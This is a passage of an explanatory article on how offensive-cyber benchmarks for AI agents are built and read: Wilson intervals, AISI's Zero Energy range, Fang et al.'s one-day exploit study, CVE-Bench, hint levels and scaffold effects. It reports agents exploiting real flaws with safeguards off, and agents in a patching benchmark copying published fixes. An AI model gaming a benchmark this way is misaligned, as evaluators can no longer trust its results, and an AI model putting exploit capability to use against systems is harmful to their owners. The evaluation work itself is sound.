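Faulty tasks also lower the highest possible score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it set the maximum at 95%. It suspects the true maximum is lower still, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts, and leading models cause a crash of some kind in at least 95% of tasks. A CyberGym score in the eighties may therefore be close to the true maximum.

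### What a small sample can show

GPT-4's 87% in 2024 was 13 successes on 15 flaws, and its 7% was one success on the same 15. With so few tasks, luck in which flaws the researchers happened to pick could move the result a long way. A confidence interval puts a size on that luck. The textbook formula works badly for small samples and extreme rates, and for 13 out of 15 it gives an upper limit of 104%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a success rate p on n tasks, its two ends are

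(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies it to some of the scores discussed so far.

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, flaws described | 13 of 15 (87%) | 62 to 96% |
| GPT-4, flaws not described | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1 to 30% |
| Best model on Cybench in 2024 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9 to 32% |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | 18 of 41 (44%) | 30 to 59% |
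| Mythos Preview on ExploitGym | 157 of 898 (17%) | 15 to 20% |

The two GPT-4 intervals do not overlap, so 15 flaws are enough to show that the descriptions made a real difference, but they are far too few to estimate either rate precisely. On Cybench in 2024, the best model solved 7 of the 40 tasks and the second-best solved 5, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

A narrow interval is easy to apply too broadly. The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger population and gives the range of success rates in that population that would fit the result. ExploitGym's interval is narrow, at 15 to 20%, but its flaws were not a random draw from all flaws. They come from open-source software that researchers could rebuild, so the interval describes flaws of that kind, tested in that way. A museum whose badge program is a closed commercial product cannot use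 it to estimate its own risk. Testing another thousand open-source flaws would narrow the interval further but would not make it apply to closed software.

### Networks with and without a planted route

AISI used to adapt public CTF puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said AISI began building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

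The designers of the early ranges placed a series of weaknesses that led from the starting point to the goal, so AISI could score how many steps an agent completed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how GPT-5.5 became the second. On another range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when every other model had failed all of its attempts.

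Zero Energy has no planted route. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no password for it. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research section.

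*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin quoted Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

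A model that fails a task has fallen short if the designers planted a way in, but otherwise there may have been no way in to find. That could have explained GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, until the other two models found a way in.

The models may have found an easier route than the designers intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so AISI has not shown that the models could break into the network as designed. Real networks can be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Most have cloud services, real users and years of accumulated clutter, some of which would help an attacker, but many also have a security team, which Zero Energy lacked.

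The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 is 76 to 100%, but it covers only further runs on Zero Energy, which is just one company network.

### A private web benchmark from the same season

A week before AISI published those results, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reported very different ones. It uses a private benchmark of 100 practice targets, called labs, which its makers built from their own research into flaws in websites and web services. The agent gets no source code or hints, and a lab counts as solved only if the agent proves that it completed all four stages. Every model runs in the same scaffold and gets one retry. BB Arena also offers labs of this kind as training material for AI, so it has some interest in showing that models still need them.

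BB Arena ranked 20 model configurations in its update of 25 November. Claude Opus 5 led with 22 labs solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 and GPT-6 Sol solved 5. Neither Astra model is in the ranking. BB Arena left out another 11 configurations because safety refusals had stopped them in more than 10 labs. The ranking therefore favours models that rarely refuse, and some of the most capable models may be missing.

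The scores of 12 out of 12 on networks and 22 out of 100 on websites come from different models, so they don't show that models are much better at breaking into networks than into websites. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model with a published result on both tests, did better on the websites. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems, offers a fairer comparison. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on it, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, compares the result with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

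| Model | Zero Energy | BB Arena | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | Not ranked | No result |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Not ranked | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful run | 12 of 100 | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 22 of 100 | No result |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Zero Energy and 38% on FrontierCyber. Safeguards and time limits may have differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Zero Energy is a single problem that a model either can or cannot solve, so scores on it jump from 0% to 100%. FrontierCyber's challenges span several levels of predicted difficulty, so scores rise gradually as models get stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol looks incapable if judged on Zero Energy alone, but it solved 34 of Irregular's challenges and 12 of BB Arena's labs.

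## Check what the agent was told

An agent that has to find a flaw before exploiting it has a harder job than one given a description of the flaw. In the best-known measurement of the difference, from April 2024, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws with a description and only one without. A critic soon offered another explanation, that the descriptions could have led the agent to ready-made answers online.

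### Fifteen flaws and a 91-line agent

Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could attack real software, since earlier tests had used toy websites and puzzles. They used only flaws that they could reproduce in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Most were in websites and web applications, and the rest were in other software, such as a Python package and a container tool. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

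The agent was only 91 lines of code. It combined GPT-4 with instructions to be creative and not give up, and it had a web browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search. The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws, even when given descriptions of them. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also exploited none, although they could not run on some of the targets. GPT-4 failed on two flaws, apparently for simple reasons. It could not navigate the menus of one web application, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English.

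Without the descriptions, finding the flaw was the bigger obstacle, but it can't have been the only one. GPT-4 exploited one of the five flaws it identified itself, compared with 13 of the 15 it had read about. The descriptions probably contained details that its own diagnosis lacked. GPT-4 also took fewer actions per run without the description (21.3 on average) than with it (24.3), even though the task was harder. It usually picked one type of attack and kept trying variations of it.

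Fang and colleagues write that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, but no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11 flaws when it had descriptions, so they may have divided by nine instead of 11. In that case the correct figure would be 5 of 11, or 45%.

### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

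Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The US government's vulnerability database linked to each of these exploits, and most were only a few lines long. The agent could search the web, so it could have found and run them. Rohlf concluded that the study had shown that GPT-4 was a useful "intelligent scanner and crawler", but not that it could write exploits.

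He also gave GPT-4 a description with no web search. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits included. This informal test seems to have covered a single flaw, so it is weak evidence about the other 14.

Outsiders could not settle the matter because Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, code or the agent's output. They said they had shown OpenAI their findings before publication, and OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompts. They offered the prompts on request and noted that other researchers withhold such details for ethical reasons. Rohlf thought publication would have put nobody at risk, since defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools. Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with Cybench and released everything, partly so that others could reproduce their work.

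Rohlf was right that the study doesn't show whether the agent wrote its exploits or retrieved them. GPT-4 succeeded on nine flaws published after its training cutoff, which rules out memory but not web search. The drop to 7% without the description is also consistent with either explanation, because the agent lost both its guidance about the flaw and the search terms that would have led it to a public exploit.

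But Rohlf's critique does not show that GPT-4 retrieved the exploits, because he had no record of what the agent searched for. He reported public exploits for 11 flaws, and GPT-4 succeeded on 13, so at least two successes came on flaws for which he reported none. GPT-4 also failed on the flaw described in Chinese, one of its two failures, even though Rohlf says that advisory contained a working example.

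Agents sometimes retrieve answers when they can. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents that searched for a bug's issue number and copied the published fix word for word. Later agents can also succeed without retrieving answers. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, two agents built exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, when no public exploit existed. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues blocked access to nearly all outside websites, and Mythos Preview still exploited 157 flaws. Rohlf's 2024 claim that there was little evidence that models could exploit complex flaws is now out of date, but his objection to the study still stands.

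The importance of the objection depends on what the score is for. Real attackers can search the web too, so a test that allows it gives a fair estimate of the danger to a museum that has not updated its software. But the same test is a poor guide to what the model could do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

### Teams of agents without descriptions

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Rohlf directly, but their group's next study addressed the problem he raised. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) withheld the descriptions of the flaws from the agents, used only flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff, and checked by hand that the agents did not search for them online.

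The researchers replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explored the website and passed instructions to a manager, which assigned agents that specialised in particular types of attack. The earlier agent had tended to stick to one type, but the manager could try another specialist if the first failed. The team succeeded at least once in five attempts on 42% of 14 web flaws. Based on ratios in the paper, the single agent scored about 21% without descriptions of the flaws and about 75% with them. Using a team therefore closed about 40% of the gap between those two scores.

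Both studies include a flaw in alf.io, a ticket reservation program, that lets anyone obtain a secret key by visiting a certain address on the server. The 91-line agent exploited the flaw when it was given the description. The far more elaborate team didn't have the description and failed, because nothing on the website mentioned the address. According to Rohlf, the exploit appears to be a single web request, so an agent that knows the address has almost nothing left to do.

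Each specialist on the team still had five or six documents about its type of attack, and the prompts included details such as a login for the site. Removing the documents lowered the five-attempt score by about a fifth and the single-attempt rate by more than half.

The study's headline score also differs between versions of the paper. *AutoPentest* (2025) cites it as 53% of 15 flaws, or 8 successes, while the later version's score is 42% of 14, or about 6. Dropping one flaw could have removed at most one success, so something else must also have changed.

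"Zero-day" in the title can mislead. Security specialists usually use the word for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Zhu and colleagues meant that the agents had no information about the flaws in advance, though all 14 were in the public catalogue. In his blog post on the study, *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the models were not finding new vulnerabilities, and his readers argued at length over the word. *ZeroDayBench* comes closer to the usual meaning, with 22 novel flaws in open-source software, but it measures whether agents can find and repair flaws, not whether they can exploit them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve its tasks on their own.

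### CVE-Bench in both settings

In 2025 the same group released CVE-Bench, which lets testers run an agent against every flaw with or without giving it a description of the flaw. All 40 flaws are rated "critical" for severity and entered the catalogue within a six-week period in May and June 2024. Rebuilding the software and reproducing the exploit took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw.

In both settings the agent has the address of a web application and a list of eight goals, such as reading the database, logging in as the administrator or taking the site offline. Achieving any one counts as success. In the one-day setting, the agent also gets the catalogue's description of the vulnerability, which is usually short. One example gives the name of a WordPress plug-in, the affected versions and the kind of check missing, but not the page to attack.

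CVE-Bench should give a clear estimate of how much a vulnerability description helps an agent, but the published scores for GPT-4o conflict. The paper's introduction gives different scores from its results section, and *CyberEvolver*, which compiled scores from several sources, lists others. The table shows the best five-attempt success rates from the paper and the higher of the two figures that *CyberEvolver* lists for each setting.

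| Where the figures appear | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench paper, introduction | Not given | 13% |
| CVE-Bench paper, results and conclusion | 13% | 25% |
| *CyberEvolver* | 10% | 12.5% |

In the second row, descriptions roughly double the success rate. In the third, they add one more success out of 40 flaws. In *CyberEvolver*'s lower figures, the success rate is slightly higher without descriptions (8%) than with them (7%). Anyone who cites CVE-Bench to show how much descriptions help should say which figures they are using.

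Descriptions did not help every agent. Zhu and colleagues tried three scaffolds, and the one with the highest score, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without descriptions. It was then free to look for any weakness, and it sometimes found one that was easier than the flaw in the description. In a payroll program it got in through the login form even though it had been pointed to a different page. CVE-Bench counts this as a success, whereas ExploitGym would not. A description is worth less when any route counts, and it can even steer the agent towards a harder one. (The payroll task also had a fault of its own, which Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, later corrected along with the scoring of several others.)

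GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench in a run where OpenAI gave it neither descriptions of the flaws nor source code. Leading models no longer need a description to exploit most of these flaws.

### A scale of help

"One-day" and "zero-day" are too coarse to describe what an agent knows, because a one-day test might give the agent a single sentence about the flaw or the complete fix. Some recent benchmarks make finer distinctions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has three levels of hints. *AgentXploit* (2026) runs the same software in different modes, including an end-to-end mode that hides the flaw and an exploit-only mode that reveals the type of flaw, the dangerous operation and the goal of the attack. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives agents a patch in compiled form, without the source code.

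The table uses the museum's badge program to show what each level of help would look like.

| Help | What the agent would have | Tests at this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program and a goal | GPT-4 without descriptions, CVE-Bench zero-day, BB Arena, Zero Energy, Cybench unguided, *AgentXploit* end-to-end |
| Background | A login and guides to common attacks | The agent-team study |
| Location | The page with the name field | *AgentCyberRange* level 1, web tasks |
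| Description | "The program does not check the length of a name" | GPT-4 with descriptions, CVE-Bench one-day, CyberGym, *AgentXploit* exploit-only |
| Crashing input | A name long enough to crash the program | ExploitGym, Anthropic's Firefox test |
| Patch | The change that adds the missing check | ExploitBench, *CyberBinGym* |
| Steps | "Which field lacks a check?", then further questions | Cybench guided |

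The order is approximate. An ExploitBench agent sees the correction but has to work out how to trigger the flaw, while an ExploitGym agent has the triggering input but not the correction. Which agent has the easier start probably varies from flaw to flaw. This is another reason Mythos Preview's 44% on ExploitBench and 17% on ExploitGym are hard to compare.

Source code is a separate kind of help that can come with any of these levels. Agents get the source code in ExploitGym and CyberGym, but not in BB Arena. The level can also vary within a benchmark. In ExploitGym, some kernel tasks come with a crash log, while others come with a description based on the write-up of a successful exploit, with the exploitation details removed.

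Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym so that testers can provide or withhold the description, the crashing input and the patch separately. Their published results all use the default setting, which withholds only the patch. Runs with the other settings would show how much each piece helps the agent across 898 flaws, far more than any of the experiments so far have covered.

### What each piece of information is worth

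A few studies have changed only the information and kept the tasks and the agent the same.

| Agent and tasks | Information added | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 known flaws | Description | 7% | 87% |
| Several agents, Linux kernel flaws | Input that triggers the flaw | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5, web tasks in *AgentCyberRange* | Addresses of the vulnerable pages | 19% | 36% |
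| Codex, 50 tasks in *CyberBinGym* | Description, on top of the patch | 24% | 20% |

The effect of giving agents more information ranges from a twelvefold increase to nothing, largely because the agents lacked different information. In *AgentCyberRange*'s web tasks, the hard part was finding the vulnerable page. Across all the agents tested, revealing its address raised the best three-attempt scores by about 12 percentage points, and further hints about the flaw added only about 3. In a second group of tasks, the agent already had access to a network and had to move deeper into it. A map of the network added nothing on average, while hints about the flaws added about 13 points.

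In *CyberBinGym*, the description helped little because the patch had already shown the agents where to look. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exploited 12 of 50 flaws without the description and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Kimi, an agent built on a Chinese model, exploited none without it and one with it. That success came from a clue in the description and took about 2.6 hours and $9.39. Without the clue, Kimi spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 on the same flaw and failed.

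Descriptions also matter less when flaws are easy to find. In February 2024, two months before the 15-flaw study, the same group tested GPT-4 on 15 other flaws in sandboxed websites. GPT-4 exploited 11 of them without any description, according to figures quoted in Rohlf's *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). These flaws were mostly common types that an agent could find by trying standard attacks.

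Even information unrelated to the flaw can affect a score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* found that scores differed considerably depending on whether the prompt explained how to build and test the software. Without those instructions, an agent had to work out the build system before it could check its changes. Exploit tests could well have the same problem, so two tests that describe a flaw identically may still give the agent different amounts of help.

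### Step-by-step guidance in Cybench

Cybench gives the agent the most help of any benchmark in the scale. Zhang and colleagues broke each of its 40 puzzles into a series of questions called subtasks. In one puzzle, the agent must first name the file that contains the login details, then the file with the flaw, then the faulty piece of code. The answer to the last question is always the flag. The agent can submit only one answer to each question, and it moves on to the next even if that answer is wrong.

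This produces three scores. The unguided score is the share of puzzles the agent solves without the questions. The guided score is the share in which it recovers the flag after working through the questions. The subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly, so an agent can earn credit on puzzles it never solves. The table shows results from a single attempt per puzzle.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score |
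|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance helped surprisingly little. The eight models together solved 31 puzzles in 320 attempts without it and 35 in 320 with it. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Most of these changes were only one or two puzzles, so many could be due to chance. The format may also have limited guided agents, which had only five rounds for each question, while unguided agents could use their 15 rounds freely.

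The benefit of guidance was clearer when Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and counted the best. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in four scaffolds each, and guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. With guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one scaffold solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 2 hours and 3 minutes, whereas unguided agents solved none that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. All the models failed the hardest puzzle, even after the questions had pointed them to the right method.

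The subtask score is the easiest of the three to misread. OpenAI's o1-preview has the highest in the table, at 46.8%, but it recovered the flag in only 10% of the puzzles, with or without guidance. The 46.8% measures correct answers to leading questions, so it isn't comparable to another model's unguided score, which measures completed attacks.

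## Check the software around the model

A published score measures a model and its scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can hide most of what the model can do. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 school-level hacking puzzles in one scaffold and 71 in another, with one attempt per puzzle in each.

### What the scaffold does on each turn

Suppose an agent is testing the museum's badge program. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal, the rules and a list of tools, and the model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply, runs it, shortens the output and adds it to the record of the run. It sends the record back to the model for the next turn. This repeats until the agent submits an answer, gives up or runs out of turns.

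Every stage can go wrong. If the scaffold misreads the model's reply, it runs a garbled command or none at all, and the agent loses a turn. Without a debugger to inspect a program's memory while it runs, the agent has to guess why an input failed. Without a browser, it may see an almost empty page when a website builds its content with JavaScript. Scaffolds also cut off slow commands. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench sets the limit at 60 seconds, which is too short to rebuild a large program with a single command.

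Shortening the output is risky because the useful part may come last. The badge program could print thousands of lines before the message that explains a crash, and an agent that sees only the beginning would miss it. ExploitBench gives the agent at most 2,000 characters of output. A skilled agent can save the output to a file and search it, but that takes extra turns.

Long runs raise a similar problem with memory, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *D-CIPHER* (2025) describes a scaffold in which a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents, each of which sees only its last five commands and their results. If an agent finds a password on its third turn, it can no longer see the password by its ninth unless it has used it or noted it again.

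Some agents stop too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 often did this in ExploitGym, where it used an average of 14 minutes of its two hours per task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. When a model stops early, the scaffold can either prompt it to continue or record a failure.

### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

Between 2023 and 2024, the best published score on InterCode-CTF, the suite of high-school puzzles, rose from 40% to 95%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) collected the earlier scores and added their own in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They worked with Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems.

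| Test | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in InterCode's original scaffold | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade's plain agent | 81 of 85 | 95% |

Palisade's agent used only ordinary commands, with no text editor or other interactive program. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had missed much of what the models could do. But the four tests used different models, different sets of puzzles and different numbers of attempts, so the table alone isn't enough to tell how much the scaffold contributed.

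Palisade's own runs separate these causes better, because most of them used GPT-4o on the same 85 puzzles.

| Set-up | Attempts per puzzle | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in a scaffold like InterCode's original | 1 | 26 |
| The same | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o in the improved scaffold | 1 | 71 |
| The same, with more turns and a plan written by o1-preview | 1 | 76 |
| The same | 5 | 81 |

The original scaffold showed the model its last five commands and only 500 characters of each result. The improved one kept the full history and up to 3,500 characters per result, added more security tools, and had the model write out its reasoning before each command. With the same model and about the same number of turns, those changes account for 45 of the 55 extra puzzles solved between the first row and the last. The other ten came from a stronger model for planning, more turns and repeated attempts.

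The models' ranking with the original scaffold was also misleading. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 puzzles, while the newer GPT-4o solved 26. Someone who saw only those results might have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking.

Excluded puzzles explain much of the apparent gap between EnIGMA and Palisade. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 puzzles because 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required looking at images, and one had an outdated answer. Counting those 15 as failures would lower Palisade's score from 95% to 81%. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85 puzzles (85%), four fewer than Palisade's agent solved in one attempt. EnIGMA may have solved some of the 15, which would make the real gap wider.

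The exclusions also leave few puzzles in some categories. Turtayev and colleagues report a perfect score on binary exploitation, the category closest to the exploit building in ExploitGym, but they kept only one of its four puzzles. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) instead drops ten puzzles as unsolvable and keeps 90, so published InterCode-CTF scores are shares of at least four different totals.

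The low DeepMind score is the hardest to interpret because both the model, Gemini 1.0, and the scaffold were different. Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini 1.0 in their own scaffold, where it might have done much better or might have been too weak to benefit.

### Which parts of a scaffold matter

Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out which parts of their agent mattered. They again allowed five attempts per puzzle.

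| Change to the best agent | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| The weaker GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

The way the scaffold read the model's commands, which few readers would think to ask about, mattered nearly as much as whether the model was strong or weak. GPT-4o-mini in the good scaffold also did far better than GPT-4o in the old one, where GPT-4o solved only 43 puzzles even with ten attempts.

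With most of the single changes, the agent solved only two to four fewer puzzles, which could partly be chance. The test also understates how much the parts matter together, because an agent with five attempts can often make up for one missing part.

More elaborate designs did not always help. Turtayev and colleagues tested a scaffold that generated five possible commands on each turn, ran them all and followed up the most promising. It solved 62 puzzles, nine fewer than the simpler agent that reasoned once and acted.

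The value of interactive tools seems to depend on the rest of the scaffold. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that its agent's score on InterCode-CTF fell from 73% to 61% without an interactive environment. Palisade's agent scored above 73% on the same benchmark with no interactive tools.

General-purpose agents have since caught up with some specialised ones. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several hacking agents of increasing complexity and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 30 web puzzles. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the purpose-built agents, and had trouble with the same kinds of puzzle. But Claude Code is itself an elaborate scaffold, so a bare loop might not do as well.

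### Project Naptime

Six months before the Palisade study, Glazunov and Brand (2024) had made a similar argument about CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Meta had found that language models did poorly on the tests and were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Glazunov and Brand, of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each test showed the model the whole source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning or running anything.

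Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model work more like a human researcher. It could look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 24% to 76% on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

These headline figures reflect changes other than the scaffold. The models had one attempt in the original tests and up to 20 in the new ones. For the second group of tests, Glazunov and Brand also rebuilt the programs with a checking tool that makes them crash more reliably when a memory error occurs. The 24% and the 76% must also come from different models, because GPT-4 Turbo scored the 76% but only 16% in Meta's results. The next table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores with and without Naptime for the same number of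 attempts.

| Tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 71% | 20% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption, rebuilt | 32% | 36% | 42% | 76% |
| The same, without an easy shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On the first group, Naptime made a very large difference. Meta's prompt reached only 20% after 20 attempts, entirely from partial solutions worth half a point each. On the second group, the rebuilt programs had already raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 16% to 32% without Naptime, which added only four points when the model had one attempt. Naptime helped much more over 20 attempts, probably because independent attempts led the agent to try different ideas.

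The last row corrects a fault that Glazunov and Brand found while reading the results. Some test programs contained a check that an ordinary invalid character could trigger, so a model could crash them without finding the intended flaw. After they removed the check, the 76% fell to 55%. That is still well above the 32% without Naptime, but quoting the rise "from 24% to 76%" as the effect of a better scaffold overstates that effect.

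Weaker models benefited less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests with one attempt rose from 1% to 4%, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that small models struggle to use several tools in the right order. The wording of the prompt also lowered some weaker models' scores. Meta's prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

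### Coaching and vendor tools in ExploitBench

ExploitBench is more recent and makes a cleaner comparison. Lee and Brumley ran each model in up to three arms, with the same flaws and turn limit in each. In the main arm, every model used the same simple scaffold, prompt and tools. The second arm added automatic coaching. In the third, they ran only GPT-5.5, using Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

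The scaffold sent three kinds of coaching message. If an agent went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the scaffold instructed it to submit what it had. After three quarters of the turns, the scaffold reported how many were left and suggested consolidating. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to continue. None of the messages contained information about the flaw.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox. Lee and Brumley call this middle tier of the benchmark's scale "engine primitives."

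| Model | Common scaffold | With coaching | Vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | Not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | Not run |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | Not run |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | Not run |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | Not run |

Coaching raised GPT-5.5's count by two thirds and halved Gemini's, which reversed their ranking. Lee and Brumley conclude that a coached score reflects both hacking ability and how a model responds to instructions mid-run, and treat the uncoached score as the main result.

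Failed connections to Google's service explain part of Gemini's drop. They ended runs early, and the coached runs had roughly three times as many of them. The number of flaws for which Gemini reached the faulty code, the easiest step, also fell from 40 to 29, which suggests that many runs ended before the agent had done much. The 8 therefore probably understates what a coached Gemini could do.

For Mythos Preview, coaching slightly raised the count in the table but lowered the number of flaws on which it achieved full code execution from 18 to 16. Opus 4.7 didn't achieve full code execution on more flaws with coaching either, even though it often gave up early in ExploitGym. The main prompt in ExploitBench already forbids agents from giving up, so the coaching may have had little to add.

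GPT-5.5 achieved code execution only once in the study, on one flaw in one of three runs, using Codex. In the common scaffold, it had already completed every other step on that flaw, so Codex added only the last one. When Cheng and colleagues described the benchmark's leaderboard a week later, GPT-5.5 had achieved code execution on two flaws, still only with a proprietary scaffold.

Summaries can easily omit which arm a number came from. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about 50% of the time. In the study, GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on at most two of the 41 flaws in any arm. The 50% looks more like the 20 or 22 flaws on which it controlled memory inside the sandbox, in Codex or with coaching. If so, the summary omits the scaffold and confuses controlling memory inside the sandbox with getting outside it.

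### Settings that rarely appear in a headline

Even within one scaffold, an evaluator has to choose settings for the model. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, a study mainly from New York University, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran the D-CIPHER scaffold on 50 CTF puzzles and varied three of these settings.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Top-p limits that choice to the most likely words, and a value of 1.0 removes the limit. The maximum token setting caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply.

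Claude 4 Sonnet did best with the scaffold's default settings: a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a maximum reply length of 4,096 tokens. It solved 38 puzzles with the defaults, and between 32 and 34 when top-p was 0.85 or lower. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the defaults and 21 with a temperature of 0.6, but only 10 when the maximum reply length doubled to 8,192 tokens.

A change that sounds like a benefit halved GPT-4.1's score. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer replies distracted the models or became too wordy, though they did not test this. They measured single attempts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, and the difference between 21 and 20 certainly could. They also picked the puzzles partly based on earlier D-CIPHER results and tested no other scaffold, so the best settings may not work best with others.

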